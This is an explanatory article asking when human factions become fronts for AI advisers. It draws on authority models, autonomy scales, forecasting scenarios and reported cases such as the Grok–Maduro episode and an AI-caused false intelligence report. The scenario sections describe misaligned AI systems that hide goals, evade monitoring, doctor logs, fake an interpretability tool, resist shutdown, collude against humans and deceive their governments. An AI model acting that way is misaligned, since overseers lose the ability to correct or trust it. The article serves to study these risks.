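# Human factions as fronts for their AI advisers

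## What does it mean for a human faction to be a front for its AI adviser?

A human faction is a front for its AI adviser when its leaders hold office and sign decisions that the AI in effect makes. The idea is part of a wider debate about whether people will keep control of governments, companies and political movements as AI systems do more of the planning.

Two neighbouring states, Orvia and Tessel, dispute fishing rights in the strait between them. Each foreign ministry drafts its offers with an AI system, and the two systems come from rival companies. Whenever Tessel makes a proposal, the president of Orvia receives a two-page brief that evening. The brief contains a summary of the proposal, an assessment of what Tessel probably wants, and a reply ready for her signature. Over eleven weeks she reads every brief and signs forty replies without changing any. Tessel's prime minister works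 the same way, and in the twelfth week the two leaders sign a treaty in front of the cameras. Both hold office lawfully and nobody has coerced them, but it is unclear whether they or their AI systems settled the fishing rights.

Here, a faction is any government, firm or movement that competes with others and has recognised human leaders. Orvia and Tessel are factions, and two oil companies would be too. An adviser is an AI system that makes recommendations while a human formally chooses. A delegate is an AI system that negotiates or acts in a human's name without approval of each step. An AI system is misaligned when its aims differ from those its developers or users intended. An AI faction is one AI system, or several acting together, pursuing aims that rival AI systems do not share. If Orvia's and Tessel's systems had each come to pursue different aims of their own, there would be two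 contests over the strait, one between the states and one between the systems, and newspapers would report only the first.

Misaligned AI factions that steer governments are hypothetical. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn that many scenarios of this type depend on capabilities nobody has yet demonstrated or on social conditions that may never arise, and that evidence for one step in a scenario is not evidence for the others. Reliance on AI advice, however, has already begun. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, point to AI systems that draft contracts and analyse legal documents, and they think politicians may come to ask such systems which laws to pass.

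### Formal and real authority

Economists described the president's position long before modern chatbots existed. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what is decided. Its examples include shareholders, who have limited control over their board, and a country's president, who really controls only a small number of the executive branch's decisions. The gap comes from differences in information. A boss can always overrule a subordinate, but she will hold back if the subordinate knows much more than she does and their objectives don't conflict too much.

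In their model a boss and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is worth doing. The boss succeeds with probability E, the subordinate with probability e. A boss who knows the answer picks her own favourite. A boss who does not know, but whose subordinate does, approves the subordinate's favourite, because a blind pick could be disastrous and doing nothing earns nothing. If neither knows, nothing happens. So the subordinate has real authority over a share (1 − E)e of decisions. How much this costs the boss depends on congruence, written α, which in the simplest version of the model is the probability that both prefer the same project. If B is the value of her favourite project and g(E) the cost of her own inquiries, she can expect

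EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E).

Suppose Orvia's president knows enough to judge one reply in ten (E = 0.1) and the system always knows enough (e = 1), so the system has real authority over nine replies in ten. If α is 0.8, she gets 82% of what a fully informed president would get, before subtracting the effort of her own reading. If α is 0.3, she gets 37%. She would get only 10% if she refused every reply she could not judge, so she should keep signing in either case. Rubber-stamping, which means approving a proposal without the information or effort needed to judge it, can be a sensible policy for a busy person.

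That result depends on Aghion and Tirole's assumption that the subordinate's preferred option never leaves the boss worse off than doing nothing. This assumption fits employees better than misaligned AI systems. If instead the system's preferred option harms Orvia as much as a good deal would have helped it whenever the two preferences diverge, then at α = 0.3 the president's 37% becomes a loss of 26%, and she ought to stop signing at once. She would have trouble finding this out, because the system giving her bad advice also writes her briefs.

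### From adviser to delegate

The president may not have signed everything at first. Engineers have graded this sort of handover since 1978, when Sheridan and Verplank published a ten-level scale of automation for remotely operated undersea work. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which classifies companies' in-house AI agents by risk, still begins its account of autonomy with that scale. Five steps are enough to describe a leader who takes advice.

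| Step | What the AI system does | What the president still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Summarises Tessel's messages, the catch data and the law | The aim, the options, the choice and the talks |
| Options | Drafts several offers and estimates what each would bring | The aim, the choice among the offers, and the right to ask for another |
| One recommendation | Puts forward a single offer | Yes, no, or "try again" |
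| Negotiation | Trades offers with Tessel's system | The limits she set beforehand, the power to recall the system, and the final yes or no |
| Action and report | Concludes agreements, carries them out and tells her afterwards | An off switch, and whatever she can learn from the report |

Once the system starts to negotiate, it is a delegate rather than an adviser. A parliament might debate that change, but the drop from several offers to one is easier to miss. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade AI agents by the role left for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. In their example of an imaginary research assistant, the agent may ask a consultant what she needs from the final report, but it asks an approver to confirm a format it has already picked. In Orvia, a system that treats the president as a consultant asks which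 fishing grounds she could bear to lose, while one that treats her as an approver gives her a finished map. She can refuse the map, but she no longer has to say what she wants, and after a few months she may not have worked it out.

Feng and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that a final signature adds much safety. They argue that an agent whose actions need only a user's simple approval poses risks similar to those of an agent that needs no approval. They also list as unsolved the problem of detecting a misaligned agent that gradually persuades a disengaged user to approve risky actions.

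The table does not measure how far the president has become a front, though. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) objects to one-dimensional scales because they imply that more automation always means less human control. (He notes that Sheridan himself was surprised at how seriously people took the levels.) Shneiderman would plot automation and control on separate axes. A surgical robot, for example, is highly automated and gives the surgeon finer control over the incision. His example of excessive automation is the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX. Its designers believed that it could not fail, so the manual did not describe it and nobody trained the pilots to override it.

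His point applies to Orvia in both directions. Suppose the president lets the system negotiate, but she wrote its limits herself, a small team of diplomats reads the transcripts, and she has recalled it twice when she disliked where the talks were going. She has delegated a lot, but she is not a front. Now suppose she chooses every offer herself, but everything she knows about Tessel comes from the system's summaries. She may well be a front already, even at the top of the table. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such scales, also places the risk of over-reliance at a level below the one where the AI takes on any substantive role.

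Whether a faction is a front depends on whether the person taking the AI's advice could do otherwise, and with what help. Sienicki and Sienicki make the same allowance for humanity as a whole. They write that delegation alone is not disempowerment, because people may keep effective decision rights, replacement options and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

### Whose aims are in the replies?

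Forty signatures on forty unaltered replies fit several stories, and they call for very different responses.

The most ordinary explanation is that the advice was good and the president agreed with it. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a fully informed boss also approves a subordinate's project when it is the boss's favourite, so an outsider can learn very little from a perfect record of acceptance. An outsider could see the president's authority only if something changed. If she had decided in the sixth week that she cared more about the gas under the seabed than about the fish, the seventh week's replies would have been about gas.

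Another possibility is that people are steering the president through the system. The company that trained it might have tuned it to favour settlements that open Orvia's waters to one of its clients. An official in her own ministry might have written standing instructions that rule out concessions she would gladly have made. The replies then serve the interests of the company or the official, whatever the president cares about. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish harmful human use from misalignment because it may begin with a system that works exactly as intended. The two overlap a little, since to the president a secretly tuned adviser is also misaligned. She is its user and never intended the aims it serves. But those aims still belong to some person, so she has the same problem that rulers have always had with courtiers and lobbyists. Once she finds out who is responsible, she can dismiss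 them, sue them or bargain with them.

This subject takes its name from the possibility that nobody chose the adviser's aims. Training can give a system objectives that its designers did not intend. Such a system might then favour actions that secure it more computing power, longer operation or more freedom to act, because these help with many different goals. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that this requires neither consciousness nor hatred of people, and they add that it does not imply that every capable system must seek power. If this happened in Orvia, the adviser's replies would follow neither the president's wishes nor the company's interests, and Orvia's ports, navy and vote in international bodies would serve ends that no human holds.

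Only in that case is Orvia part of an AI faction. The only culprit to dismiss would be the system itself, and a president who consults it about everything would presumably consult it about the dismissal too. The stories can also overlap, since a system that a company has tuned for its own profit may have picked up other aims that the company doesn't know about. Any of them could produce a decent fishing treaty, because even a misaligned adviser with long-term aims has good reason to give excellent fishing advice for as long as this helps it remain the adviser.

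### Why a front cannot bargain

If rival AI systems competed for influence, human groups might have something to trade with them, since AI systems need computers, electricity and legal permissions, which people control for now. In the fictional scenario of AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a misaligned system courts dozens of national leaders partly for that reason.

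*Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, proposes deals with early misaligned AI systems to help prevent takeover attempts by more dangerous ones that come later. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes the simplest deal as a carefully worded prompt that offers a set reward, such as money or computing time, for something that humans can verify. Experts disagree about what other forms a deal might take and whether the idea deserves attention at all.

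Any such bargain needs a human party that can give or withhold support depending on what the other side does. Suppose Tessel's system makes Orvia a better offer: generous fishing rights if Orvia shuts down its present adviser and moves its data centres to Tessel's side. When the message reaches the foreign ministry, Orvia's adviser translates it, summarises it, estimates the chance that the promise is a trick, and drafts a refusal. The president signs the refusal without ever having properly heard the offer.

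The damage goes beyond one lost deal. A rival that understands how Orvia works will stop making offers to the president, because nothing she is told changes what Orvia does, and will deal only with her adviser, if it deals with anyone. Her adviser doesn't need to concede anything to keep her support, because she can't take it elsewhere. Orvia's assets are worth as much as before, but whoever controls them gets what others offer for their use. To be more than a front, a leader must also be able to refuse the adviser without heavy losses. *Gradual disempowerment*, an overview by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a scenario in which corporate boards go against their AI systems' advice and their share price plummets. Such boards still have the right to refuse, but it is of little use to them.

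This kind of leverage requires independent choice, but independent choice may well not be enough. The essay *a common sense case for mutually misaligned agis allying* starts from the hope that humans could play rival AI systems off against each other, since systems that do not share our aims probably do not share one another's either. It responds with a story in which two hostile colonial powers visit a tribe. A clever member of the tribe, who knows the land, offers to help one power trap the other in return for protection. The offer is sensible and asks little in return. But the two powers meet each other far more often than they meet him, and between his visits they use his scheme as a bargaining chip with each other, until the rival power makes a counter-offer that he could not match. They settle at the tribe's expense, though neither is loyal to the other. The essay adds that very advanced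 systems might form even closer ties, for instance by jointly building a successor that provably serves a weighted mix of their aims.

An analogy like this cannot show how real AI systems would behave, and the more exotic additions assume machines far beyond human ability. But it does identify a second requirement, a regular part in the decision-making. The man in the story lacked that and lost. He did know the land himself, hear both sides and choose whom to approach, whereas the president of Orvia cannot do the same on questions about fish.

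A faction can be a front for its AI adviser on one matter and independent on another. If its leader signs every reply the system drafts about fishing without changing it, but would refuse, on her own judgement and against the system's advice, to lease out a naval base, then she can still bargain over the base.

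## How do scenarios of rival AI systems portray the humans allied with them?

The most detailed descriptions of a government acting as a front for a misaligned AI system come from scenarios, which are invented histories of the near future written by people trying to forecast it. In two long scenarios, human leaders stay in office and keep making decisions almost until the end. How much those decisions matter depends largely on where the leaders get their information.

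AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario of competing AI systems begins in January 2027, with three American companies and one Chinese company, DeepCent, racing to build systems that can do AI research. By September the most capable system is Agent-4, made by the American company OpenBrain. Agent-4 has developed, and is hiding, long-term goals that conflict with its developers' goals. DeepCent's system, Deep-1, is also misaligned, but an American rival, Elara-3, turns out to be aligned.

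### DeepCent and its adviser

By the autumn, Deep-1 runs DeepCent in practice. It handles security, writes the code that trains new models and chooses which experiments to run, while the human staff monitor it and give the orders. In October, the staff give Deep-1 a copy of Agent-4 that Chinese hackers have stolen, so that it can learn from it. They suspect an American trap, but they leave it to Deep-1 to look for one. They don't know that Agent-4, which helped to guard OpenBrain's network, let the hackers in because it expected its developers to shut it down and wanted an ally. Deep-1 gets round DeepCent's monitoring, talks to Agent-4 and joins forces with it.

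A few weeks later the US government publishes test results suggesting that Agent-4 is misaligned, and DeepCent has to decide whether to keep using its copies. Chinese researchers rely heavily on Deep-1 to interpret the results, and Deep-1 nudges them towards doubting the tests. Most remain unsure, but they lean towards thinking that Agent-4 is, if anything, better aligned than Elara-3, and that the Americans condemned it for refusing to serve their ambitions. This explanation suits China's leaders, who already believed that the US wanted to dominate the world.

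DeepCent freezes Agent-4 anyway. Its managers still worry about sabotage, and they can be careful because internal benchmarks suggest that Deep-1, which they rename Deep-2, is now nearly as good. If DeepCent were a complete front for its adviser, it could not have gone against the adviser's hints like this. But the managers don't apply the same caution to Deep-2, and Agent-4 copies itself to servers around the world before the freeze takes full effect.

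### An offer to several dozen governments

By November, Agent-4 has lost its hosts in both countries. It leaks its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that any government with enough computers can run it, then writes to political leaders in several dozen countries. It tells them that the US shut it down because it refused to be a tool of American dominance. It admits that they have reason not to trust it completely, but claims that they should trust the US even less. It says that within a year the Americans will have a superintelligence, a system far more capable than Agent-4, and other countries will become client states or disappear. It offers technology that would put them on a level with the US for now, and promises that they could see everything it did and shut it down whenever they liked. It also tells leaders it considers susceptible what it could do for them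 personally.

Washington also makes the leaders a competing offer. It sets aside 15% of American AI computing power for governments that let US auditors inspect their large data centres, and gives those governments access to Elara-3. The closest allies also get a limited vote on how the US develops AI. Washington threatens trade restrictions against any country that runs Agent-4. The closest allies accept quickly and some other countries follow. More than a dozen refuse, including Russia, Iran, Brazil, India and Pakistan, and cautiously start using Agent-4 for low-stakes tasks.

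This is perhaps the most open human choice in the scenario, and the governments that refuse the American offer have understandable reasons. Accepting it would leave them dependent on Washington, with no guarantee of access to later models. But Agent-4 and Deep-2 have shaped much of what these governments believe about American intentions by spreading anti-American stories through chatbots and tens of thousands of disguised accounts. The governments also have only Agent-4's word that they could pull the plug.

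Agent-4's human allies lose control afterwards, in small steps. Agent-4 secretly helps hackers, terrorists and organised criminals, and the governments that let it into their police work and cyberdefence then see crime fall sharply. An interior minister there could draw the wrong conclusion from accurate crime figures. As fear of war grows, many of these governments let Agent-4 run the targeting of their drone swarms and cruise missiles. Others refuse, and Agent-4 hacks into their military software instead. The leaders who refuse have not become a front, at least on this matter, because they made their own decision and Agent-4 had to get round it.

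### One treaty, two briefings

On 4 December an Iranian drone swarm hits an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China warn that further AI progress could justify a nuclear response. American leaders are tempted to ignore the threats, but Elara-3 persuades them not to. It points out that Agent-4 and Deep-2 are behind many of the threats and don't fear retaliation as people do, and it advises a deal. The US destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure and doesn't retaliate further.

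Agent-4 and Deep-2 had put their chance of a takeover at only 10%, and much of that depended on turning humans against each other. They now approach Elara-3 with no humans listening. The three systems agree that Deep-2 will get half the resources of space and Agent-4 a quarter, while Elara-3 will manage the remaining quarter for the US and its allies. To enforce the bargain, they will design a new system, Consensus-1, which will run on most of the world's AI chips. The public will see an AI arms-control treaty enforced by Consensus-1.

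Elara-3 reports the whole conversation to the White House, which decides that the deal, though risky, seems the only way forward. Agent-4 and Deep-2 tell their governments about the arms-control treaty but leave out the division of space. Washington and Beijing ratify the same treaty, but the Chinese leaders don't know its purpose. In later decades they fall from power and discover too late that their adviser had betrayed them.

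The American leaders do much better, though they don't negotiate either. They hear about the talks after the AI systems have settled the terms, and can then accept the terms or risk a war. Nobody asks them beforehand what they would be willing to give up.

### A charade of leadership

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells an earlier version, with a single leading American company, OpenBrain. In the autumn of 2027, OpenBrain's own safety researchers warn that Agent-4 may be misaligned. The evidence is circumstantial, and the rival company DeepCent is two months behind. The scenario's two endings diverge when a committee of managers and government officials votes on whether to keep using Agent-4. In the "Race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue.

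Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 learns from the company's emails and messages what sort of evidence would make the committee stop, and makes sure the committee never sees any. It also builds a fake tool for reading a model's thoughts, which gives correct results when people test it but otherwise falsely reports that the model's thoughts are harmless. Within months it is advising most senior officials in the US government, and those who refuse to use it lose out to rivals who do. By mid-2028 it still needs permission for major decisions, but the authorities nearly always give it, and their authority is now only formal.

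Agent-5 also convinces American commanders that China is using its AI to build terrifying weapons. The Chinese systems tell Beijing the same about the US, and both countries arm themselves. By this time the two sides' AI systems have agreed to support each other against the humans. In 2029 they propose a peace in which both countries will replace their systems with a joint successor, also called Consensus-1, whose official aim is for everyone to flourish. Neither government has an honest adviser, so no human learns that the successor is really a compromise between the two systems' own aims. Both governments accept the proposal after a long debate in which much of their help comes from AI systems. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe leaders who continue to lead after that as performing a charade. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone.

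### When humans change the outcome

In the other ending, two members of the same committee change sides and it votes 6–4 to slow down. The committee cuts the link through which copies of Agent-4 share memories, and OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers. They isolate frozen copies of Agent-4 from different weeks and ask each one the same questions about its research. The copies contradict one another, so the company's leaders shut Agent-4 down and go back to older models.

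In AI Futures Project's later scenario, the president gives a similar order on less clear evidence. After someone leaks the researchers' warning to the press, the president has Agent-4 and Elara-3 examine each other. Agent-4 has already doctored its logs, and it does its best to make Elara-3 look suspicious. Government evaluators and other experts find the results ambiguous, pool their judgements and conclude that Agent-4 is more likely than not misaligned. The president orders OpenBrain to shut it down, and later has most of the company's computing power sold to Elara-3's developer.

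Both shutdowns depend on information that Agent-4 does not fully control: a memo by humans, the answers of copies that could not communicate with each other, and a rival system's report. In both cases, the humans also had an alternative to Agent-4. In the 2026 scenario, Agent-4 considers this when it chooses which governments to approach, since only the US and China have a workable alternative and so lose less by turning it away.

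The two versions of the scenario differ on how much a shutdown achieves. In the 2025 version, Agent-4 does not resist, which Daniel Kokotajlo admits is a flaw in comments published with AI Futures Project's scenario. He thinks that, realistically, it would probably find some way to resist. In the later version it does resist, and the shutdown order sends it looking for other governments. The order still helps, because Elara-3 needs the extra computing power to overtake its rivals, and without that the US would presumably have got a worse deal.

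Even in the hopeful ending of the 2025 scenario, humans act as fronts for their AI advisers. At a summit in June 2028, American delegates wear earpieces and Chinese delegates consult laptops, and the AI systems steer both sides. The Americans warn that China's adviser, DeepCent-2, is probably misaligned. The Chinese suspect a ruse but run American-designed tests in their own data centres, with older models in charge, and DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans then ask how long DeepCent-2 has been running security in those data centres. Besides its adviser's own word, China has a warning from a rival it distrusts and test results the adviser could have tampered with. DeepCent-2 later betrays China in a secret deal much like the one in the 2026 scenario.

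### Two stories from 2021

Leaders can also lose control without any AI system plotting against them. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) imagines software that recommends more profitable decisions to managers. The managers soon let it run their staff, and companies that hold back lose business. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, and even worried board members can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or just keep them content. In one variant, people ask their governments to shut the network down, but the governments find that this would require a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

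Competition drives all of this, whichever company or system takes each step. Critch compares it to a group walking to a restaurant, who will get there even if someone distracts one of them for a while. He also describes two countries with AI systems that watch for an attack. In one version the systems retaliate automatically, and in the other they alert human officers who have orders to retaliate. A malfunction starts a catastrophic war in both versions. The officers don't prevent it because they act on the faulty system's report.

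A commenter objected at the time that an aligned company could be just as automated and efficient, and asked at what point it would start using its resources against its shareholders' interests. The objection suggests that competition alone may not cause the harm. The companies in Critch's scenario do have misaligned objectives, since training tuned them for productive business and nobody fully understands the result, but they don't need to hide anything. Critch thinks people would have to work on both the systems' aims and the pressure to compete.

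Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, wrote a related story the same year. In it, people judge their AI systems by results because they can no longer follow what the factories, investments or armies are doing. Chief executives mostly decide how to delegate, and they sound well informed because AI assistants supply their talking points. When somebody raises an alarm, people can send in AI auditors. Some auditors report that all is well. Others, trained to be more sceptical, always find a problem but can't demonstrate it in terms people understand, so the leaders have no way to choose between their advisers.

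Christiano, in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, suggests that the world might become this hard to follow because AI systems could be very numerous, think very quickly and have seen far more data about their own fields than any person has. People now often have to understand a field well before they can use AI in it, but AI might take over that work too. The 2021 story was not his main forecast. In it, alignment is harder, society is more competent and the outcome is worse than he expected.

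### What the conclusion rests on

A scenario can show that a chain of events is coherent, but it is not evidence that the chain is likely. Kokotajlo and colleagues themselves call much of theirs guesswork. The similar treaties at the end of the two long scenarios don't corroborate each other either, because the main author of the 2026 one borrowed Consensus-1 from the earlier text. He had tried two other endings, ran into problems with both, and says he doesn't know whether the resemblance reflects something about the world or his own lack of imagination. Kokotajlo finds the upheaval and the treaty a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic, and thinks that the US might have kept racing and won, or that a world war might have followed. (He still takes the pattern seriously, since similar things happen quite often in the group's simulation exercises.)

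Extra detail makes a story easier to believe but less probable, because each added condition must also hold. The idea that misaligned systems will turn governments into fronts and then settle matters among themselves depends mainly on four assumptions. If these were independent and each had a 70% chance of holding, the chance of all four holding would be about one in four. This is not an estimate of the danger, because there may be other routes to the same outcome, as the 2021 stories suggest.

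One assumption is that an AI system can have stable aims of its own, hide them and pass them on to its successors. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe their account of what goes on inside such systems as speculative and controversial. They think it very plausible that nobody would catch a system like Agent-4, but they are unsure how hard a company would look. The 2026 scenario's main author is more optimistic about alignment than his colleagues, which he says is partly why Elara-3 turns out well. One of them might have written the scenario without an honest adviser.

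The systems must also be persuasive, though not extraordinarily so. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't claim that a superintelligence could convince anyone of anything. Agent-5 does ordinary lobbying, and they think the plot would still work if it were no better at this than a typical corporate lobbyist. Experiments with human volunteers can test part of this assumption. Honest systems need to persuade people too, and a reader commenting on AI Futures Project's scenario doubted that they could. He cited a survey in which only 28% of respondents knew that ChatGPT works by predicting the next word. In the scenario, four hospital deaths caused by an AI system help turn the public against the technology, but he expected people to forget such a story within days. If he is right, the pressure that leads to Agent-4's shutdown might never build.

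Rival systems must also be able to bind each other to a deal. In the 2026 scenario, Agent-4 and Deep-2 at first stay together because neither could seize power alone. Later, the three systems design Consensus-1 to hold everyone to the terms. Kokotajlo and colleagues concede that nobody can build such an enforcer today. They expect it to become easy once somebody knows how to give a superintelligence chosen aims, although it would still be tricky to check that both sides really replace their old systems. The misaligned systems must therefore solve the problem that their own developers failed to solve, and even in the story they are not entirely confident that they have. The main author also considers a collapse of the deal plausible, and says he let it hold largely because this was easier to model. Another reader complained that the scenario leaves it unclear how companies' control over resources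 passes to the AI systems. Experiments on bargaining between present-day systems can test only the more modest parts of the assumption that rival systems can bind each other.

Finally, the leaders must have no second source of advice they can use. This is nearly true in the "Race" ending, because the systems that monitor Agent-5 are either obsolete or on its side. It is much less plausible when several companies are at the frontier. The 2026 scenario's main author expects more companies to produce a wider variety of systems, which makes it more likely both that at least one is aligned and that at least one is not. He thinks an aligned system has an advantage in an argument, since a false story has flaws somewhere. In his scenario, though, more than a dozen governments chose Agent-4 when they could have had Elara-3.

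## How much strategy do governments, firms and movements already take from AI?

At least one president has asked a chatbot about a military operation, and one AI company estimates that its own system leads about a quarter of its research. In most public cases, however, the AI supplied facts or worked towards an aim that people had set. In none of them did people rely on AI nearly as much as Washington relies on Agent-5 in the "Race" ending. But the evidence is limited. It consists mostly of leaks, announcements and figures that companies publish about themselves, and a leader who signed everything a chatbot drafted would have little reason to disclose it.

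### Trump's questions to Grok

In December 2025 Elon Musk, whose company makes the chatbot Grok, came to the Oval Office for a meeting that stayed secret until the following October. *What Trump Has Built*, an article for TIME (Cortellessa, 2026), reported that President Donald Trump spent hours asking Grok about his presidency and legacy. Trump was then ordering missile strikes on Venezuelan boats that he said carried drugs, and he asked how Venezuelans would react if the US captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. Grok described Maduro as a repressive and very unpopular dictator, and predicted that many Venezuelans would be glad to see him fall. The next month Trump ordered the raid that seized Maduro. People celebrated in the streets, and Trump concluded that Grok was ingenious.

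TIME does not name its sources for this account. In the passage, which *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) quotes, one official who was in the room describes Grok's answer, and other unnamed officials describe Trump's opinion of it. A transcript would show what Grok said, but not what Trump did with the answer. *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (The Korea Times) reports that no evidence has emerged that the chatbot determined the operation.

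The question suggests that Trump was already considering the capture. Grok forecast one consequence of an option that people had already thought of, which puts the episode at the first of the steps from adviser to delegate. The headline of Euronews' *Did Trump order Maduro's kidnapping based on Grok's advice?* (2026) raises the possibility that Trump acted on Grok's advice, but the answer that TIME reported contains no recommendation.

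A forecast can still influence a decision. Cheering crowds are among the most pleasant outcomes a president could ask about, and a good human adviser would probably also have asked who would govern Venezuela the week after. The published passage doesn't make clear whether Trump asked about that or Grok's answers mentioned it. Unlike the president of Orvia, Trump still chose the questions himself.

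His reported verdict on Grok may matter more than Grok's answer. Maduro was widely known to be unpopular, so the forecast was easy, and getting it right is weak evidence of how Grok would do on a hard question. It is even weaker evidence of congruence, since an adviser can know a great deal and still have different aims. A president who sees a forecast come true has learned something about the adviser's knowledge, but he may come to trust its aims as well.

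### Who owns the conversation?

On 28 October 2026 two senior Democrats in the House of Representatives, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, wrote to Trump about the report. Their letter begins by asking whether he had been seeking Grok's advice on his official duties, so they evidently did not know (House Judiciary Committee Democrats, 2026).

Some of their complaints have little to do with AI. They object that Trump consulted Grok and not Congress, for example, but a chatbot's forecast could never have stood in for a vote to authorise force, and he could have ordered the raid without consulting either. Their worries about Musk are more relevant. A question about capturing Maduro may reveal to whoever runs the chatbot that the US is thinking of doing it. Musk has large business interests in China, one of Maduro's closest allies. (Tesla took $4.7 billion there between April and June 2026, about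 17% of its revenue.)

Raskin and Garcia also fear that a chatbot's owner could influence the president through its answers. In their main example, from July 2025, Musk had Grok changed to stop it giving "politically correct" responses, and it went on to call itself "MechaHitler" and praise Hitler. They quote Grok's explanation, which blamed Musk's recent changes, but this is weak evidence because a chatbot can't reliably report how its developers have altered it. Still, the timing suggests that an owner can change the answers every user receives, and that the result may go well beyond what he wanted.

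If Musk did shape what Trump heard about Venezuela, he influenced Trump through a machine, much as the company that tuned her adviser influenced Orvia's president. But the reported answer doesn't fit the suspicion very well, because someone protecting business interests in China would be unlikely to want to make the capture of a Chinese ally look attractive.

The letter's legal argument rests on the Presidential Records Act of 1978, which makes a president's official records public property. The act covers documents that a president or his staff create or receive in the course of official duties, and Raskin and Garcia argue that this plainly includes both the prompts and the chatbots' answers. Their demand covers ChatGPT, Claude and other chatbots as well as Grok. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, they also want to know whether the White House keeps records of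 chats on commercial platforms outside its own systems, whether the AI companies can read or retain those chats, and whether the companies can train new models on them.

The National Archives wants agencies to keep AI prompts and results if they rely on them in making decisions or conducting official business, according to FedScoop's *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. But each agency judges for itself when using AI for personal convenience has produced a record. An official who asks a chatbot to check her grammar and then, in the same conversation, asks whether the policy is any good may have created a record without noticing.

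Raskin and Garcia asked for a closed-door briefing by 5 p.m. on 11 November. A White House official told Politico that the administration preserves all the records the law requires, which did not answer the opening question in their letter. Trump's party lost the House in the midterm elections (CBS News, *60 Minutes Transcript*, 2026). Cortellessa's *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report* (2026) had noted that such a loss would put the two men in line to chair the Judiciary and Oversight committees. Committee chairs can issue subpoenas, so their requests will soon be harder to put off. If the chats survive, they could show what Trump asked and in what order, which people outside the room have not yet been able to see.

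### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, an AI system came much closer to determining what a government did. CNN revealed the case on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). The US was at war with Iran. US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, had information about the manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East, and a special operations analyst used a chatbot to examine it.

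Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* retells CNN's account of what followed. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and falsely concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. Military officials circulated the report and treated it like any other, and the military moved towards intercepting the ship. Armed personnel were preparing to board, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked more closely at the report and discovered that AI had helped to produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called off the operation.

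According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and only two of them described the preparations to board. One source said that the report "almost started a war", which is a guess about how China would have reacted. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

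Here again the AI acted as an adviser, not a delegate. It supplied a fact, and people decided what to do about it. But the fact left them little to decide, because during a war with Iran, almost any American commander who believed that a nearby ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts would have wanted to stop it. Someone with full formal power over a decision can still have only one sensible choice, given what a report says.

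The second use of AI may have done more damage than the first. Many officers would have been wary of a chatbot's raw answer about a ship's manifest, but they received a document in the usual format, apparently written by an analyst, and had no particular reason to doubt it. Unlike the president of Orvia, who knows who writes her briefs, these officers didn't know they were taking advice from an AI system, so they could not have decided to trust it less.

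The late check worked because the original evidence still existed outside the chatbot and somebody went back to it. Their reason for doing so is less clear. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* points out that there is no information on which checks the report went through before it reached the people preparing to board. If a final review is routine before such operations, the military has a working safeguard, though a late one, but if an officer just happened to be curious that day, it was mostly luck.

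The ship affair shows that a false claim from an AI system can pass from an analyst to an armed boarding party. Nothing suggests that the chatbot got the cargo wrong on purpose. But a misaligned system that wanted the US and China to clash could have produced the same report, and it would presumably have taken more care to make the evidence fit, which might have made the falsehood harder to catch.

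Raskin and Garcia cite a Bloomberg investigation that partly attributes a US strike on an Iranian elementary school, which killed at least 123 children, to the military's overreliance on AI. They do not explain what the AI contributed, so it is hard to say whether it supplied facts about the building, proposed the target or did something else. The Korea Times notes that neither the ship incident nor the school strike establishes any role for Grok.

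### From analysis to planning

The Pentagon wants AI to help with planning as well as interpret manifests. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an "Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy", with programmes for intelligence work and operational planning, including campaign planning. Military staffs usually draft several courses of action for a campaign, and the commander picks one. An AI system that drafted them would be supplying options as well as facts, and a commander who saw three plans would have no easy way of knowing that the system had left out a fourth. The strategy shows what the Pentagon intends, but it is not evidence that any commander has yet chosen a campaign plan from an AI system's list.

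Present use is broad but seems fairly shallow. The Pentagon has said that more than 1.3 million of its personnel used its GenAI.mil platform within five months and entered tens of millions of prompts. Even 90 million prompts would be only about three per person per week, and a great many of those were probably for emails and summaries. The average doesn't show how much the few hundred people who plan operations use the tools. They may use them far more heavily or not at all.

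Checking of AI output has not kept pace with its use. Officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different AI systems under different rules, with no single standard for verifying their output. Another CNN source said AI "allows you to get to a bad idea faster".

Having several suppliers gives the US government some independence. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* reports that Anthropic refused to let the military use its models to develop autonomous weapons and that the government briefly banned the company. The Pentagon reportedly made a deal in February to use Grok and signed agreements with Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon in May. A government that can switch suppliers after a dispute is in a better position than the governments in AI Futures Project's scenario that have only Agent-4.

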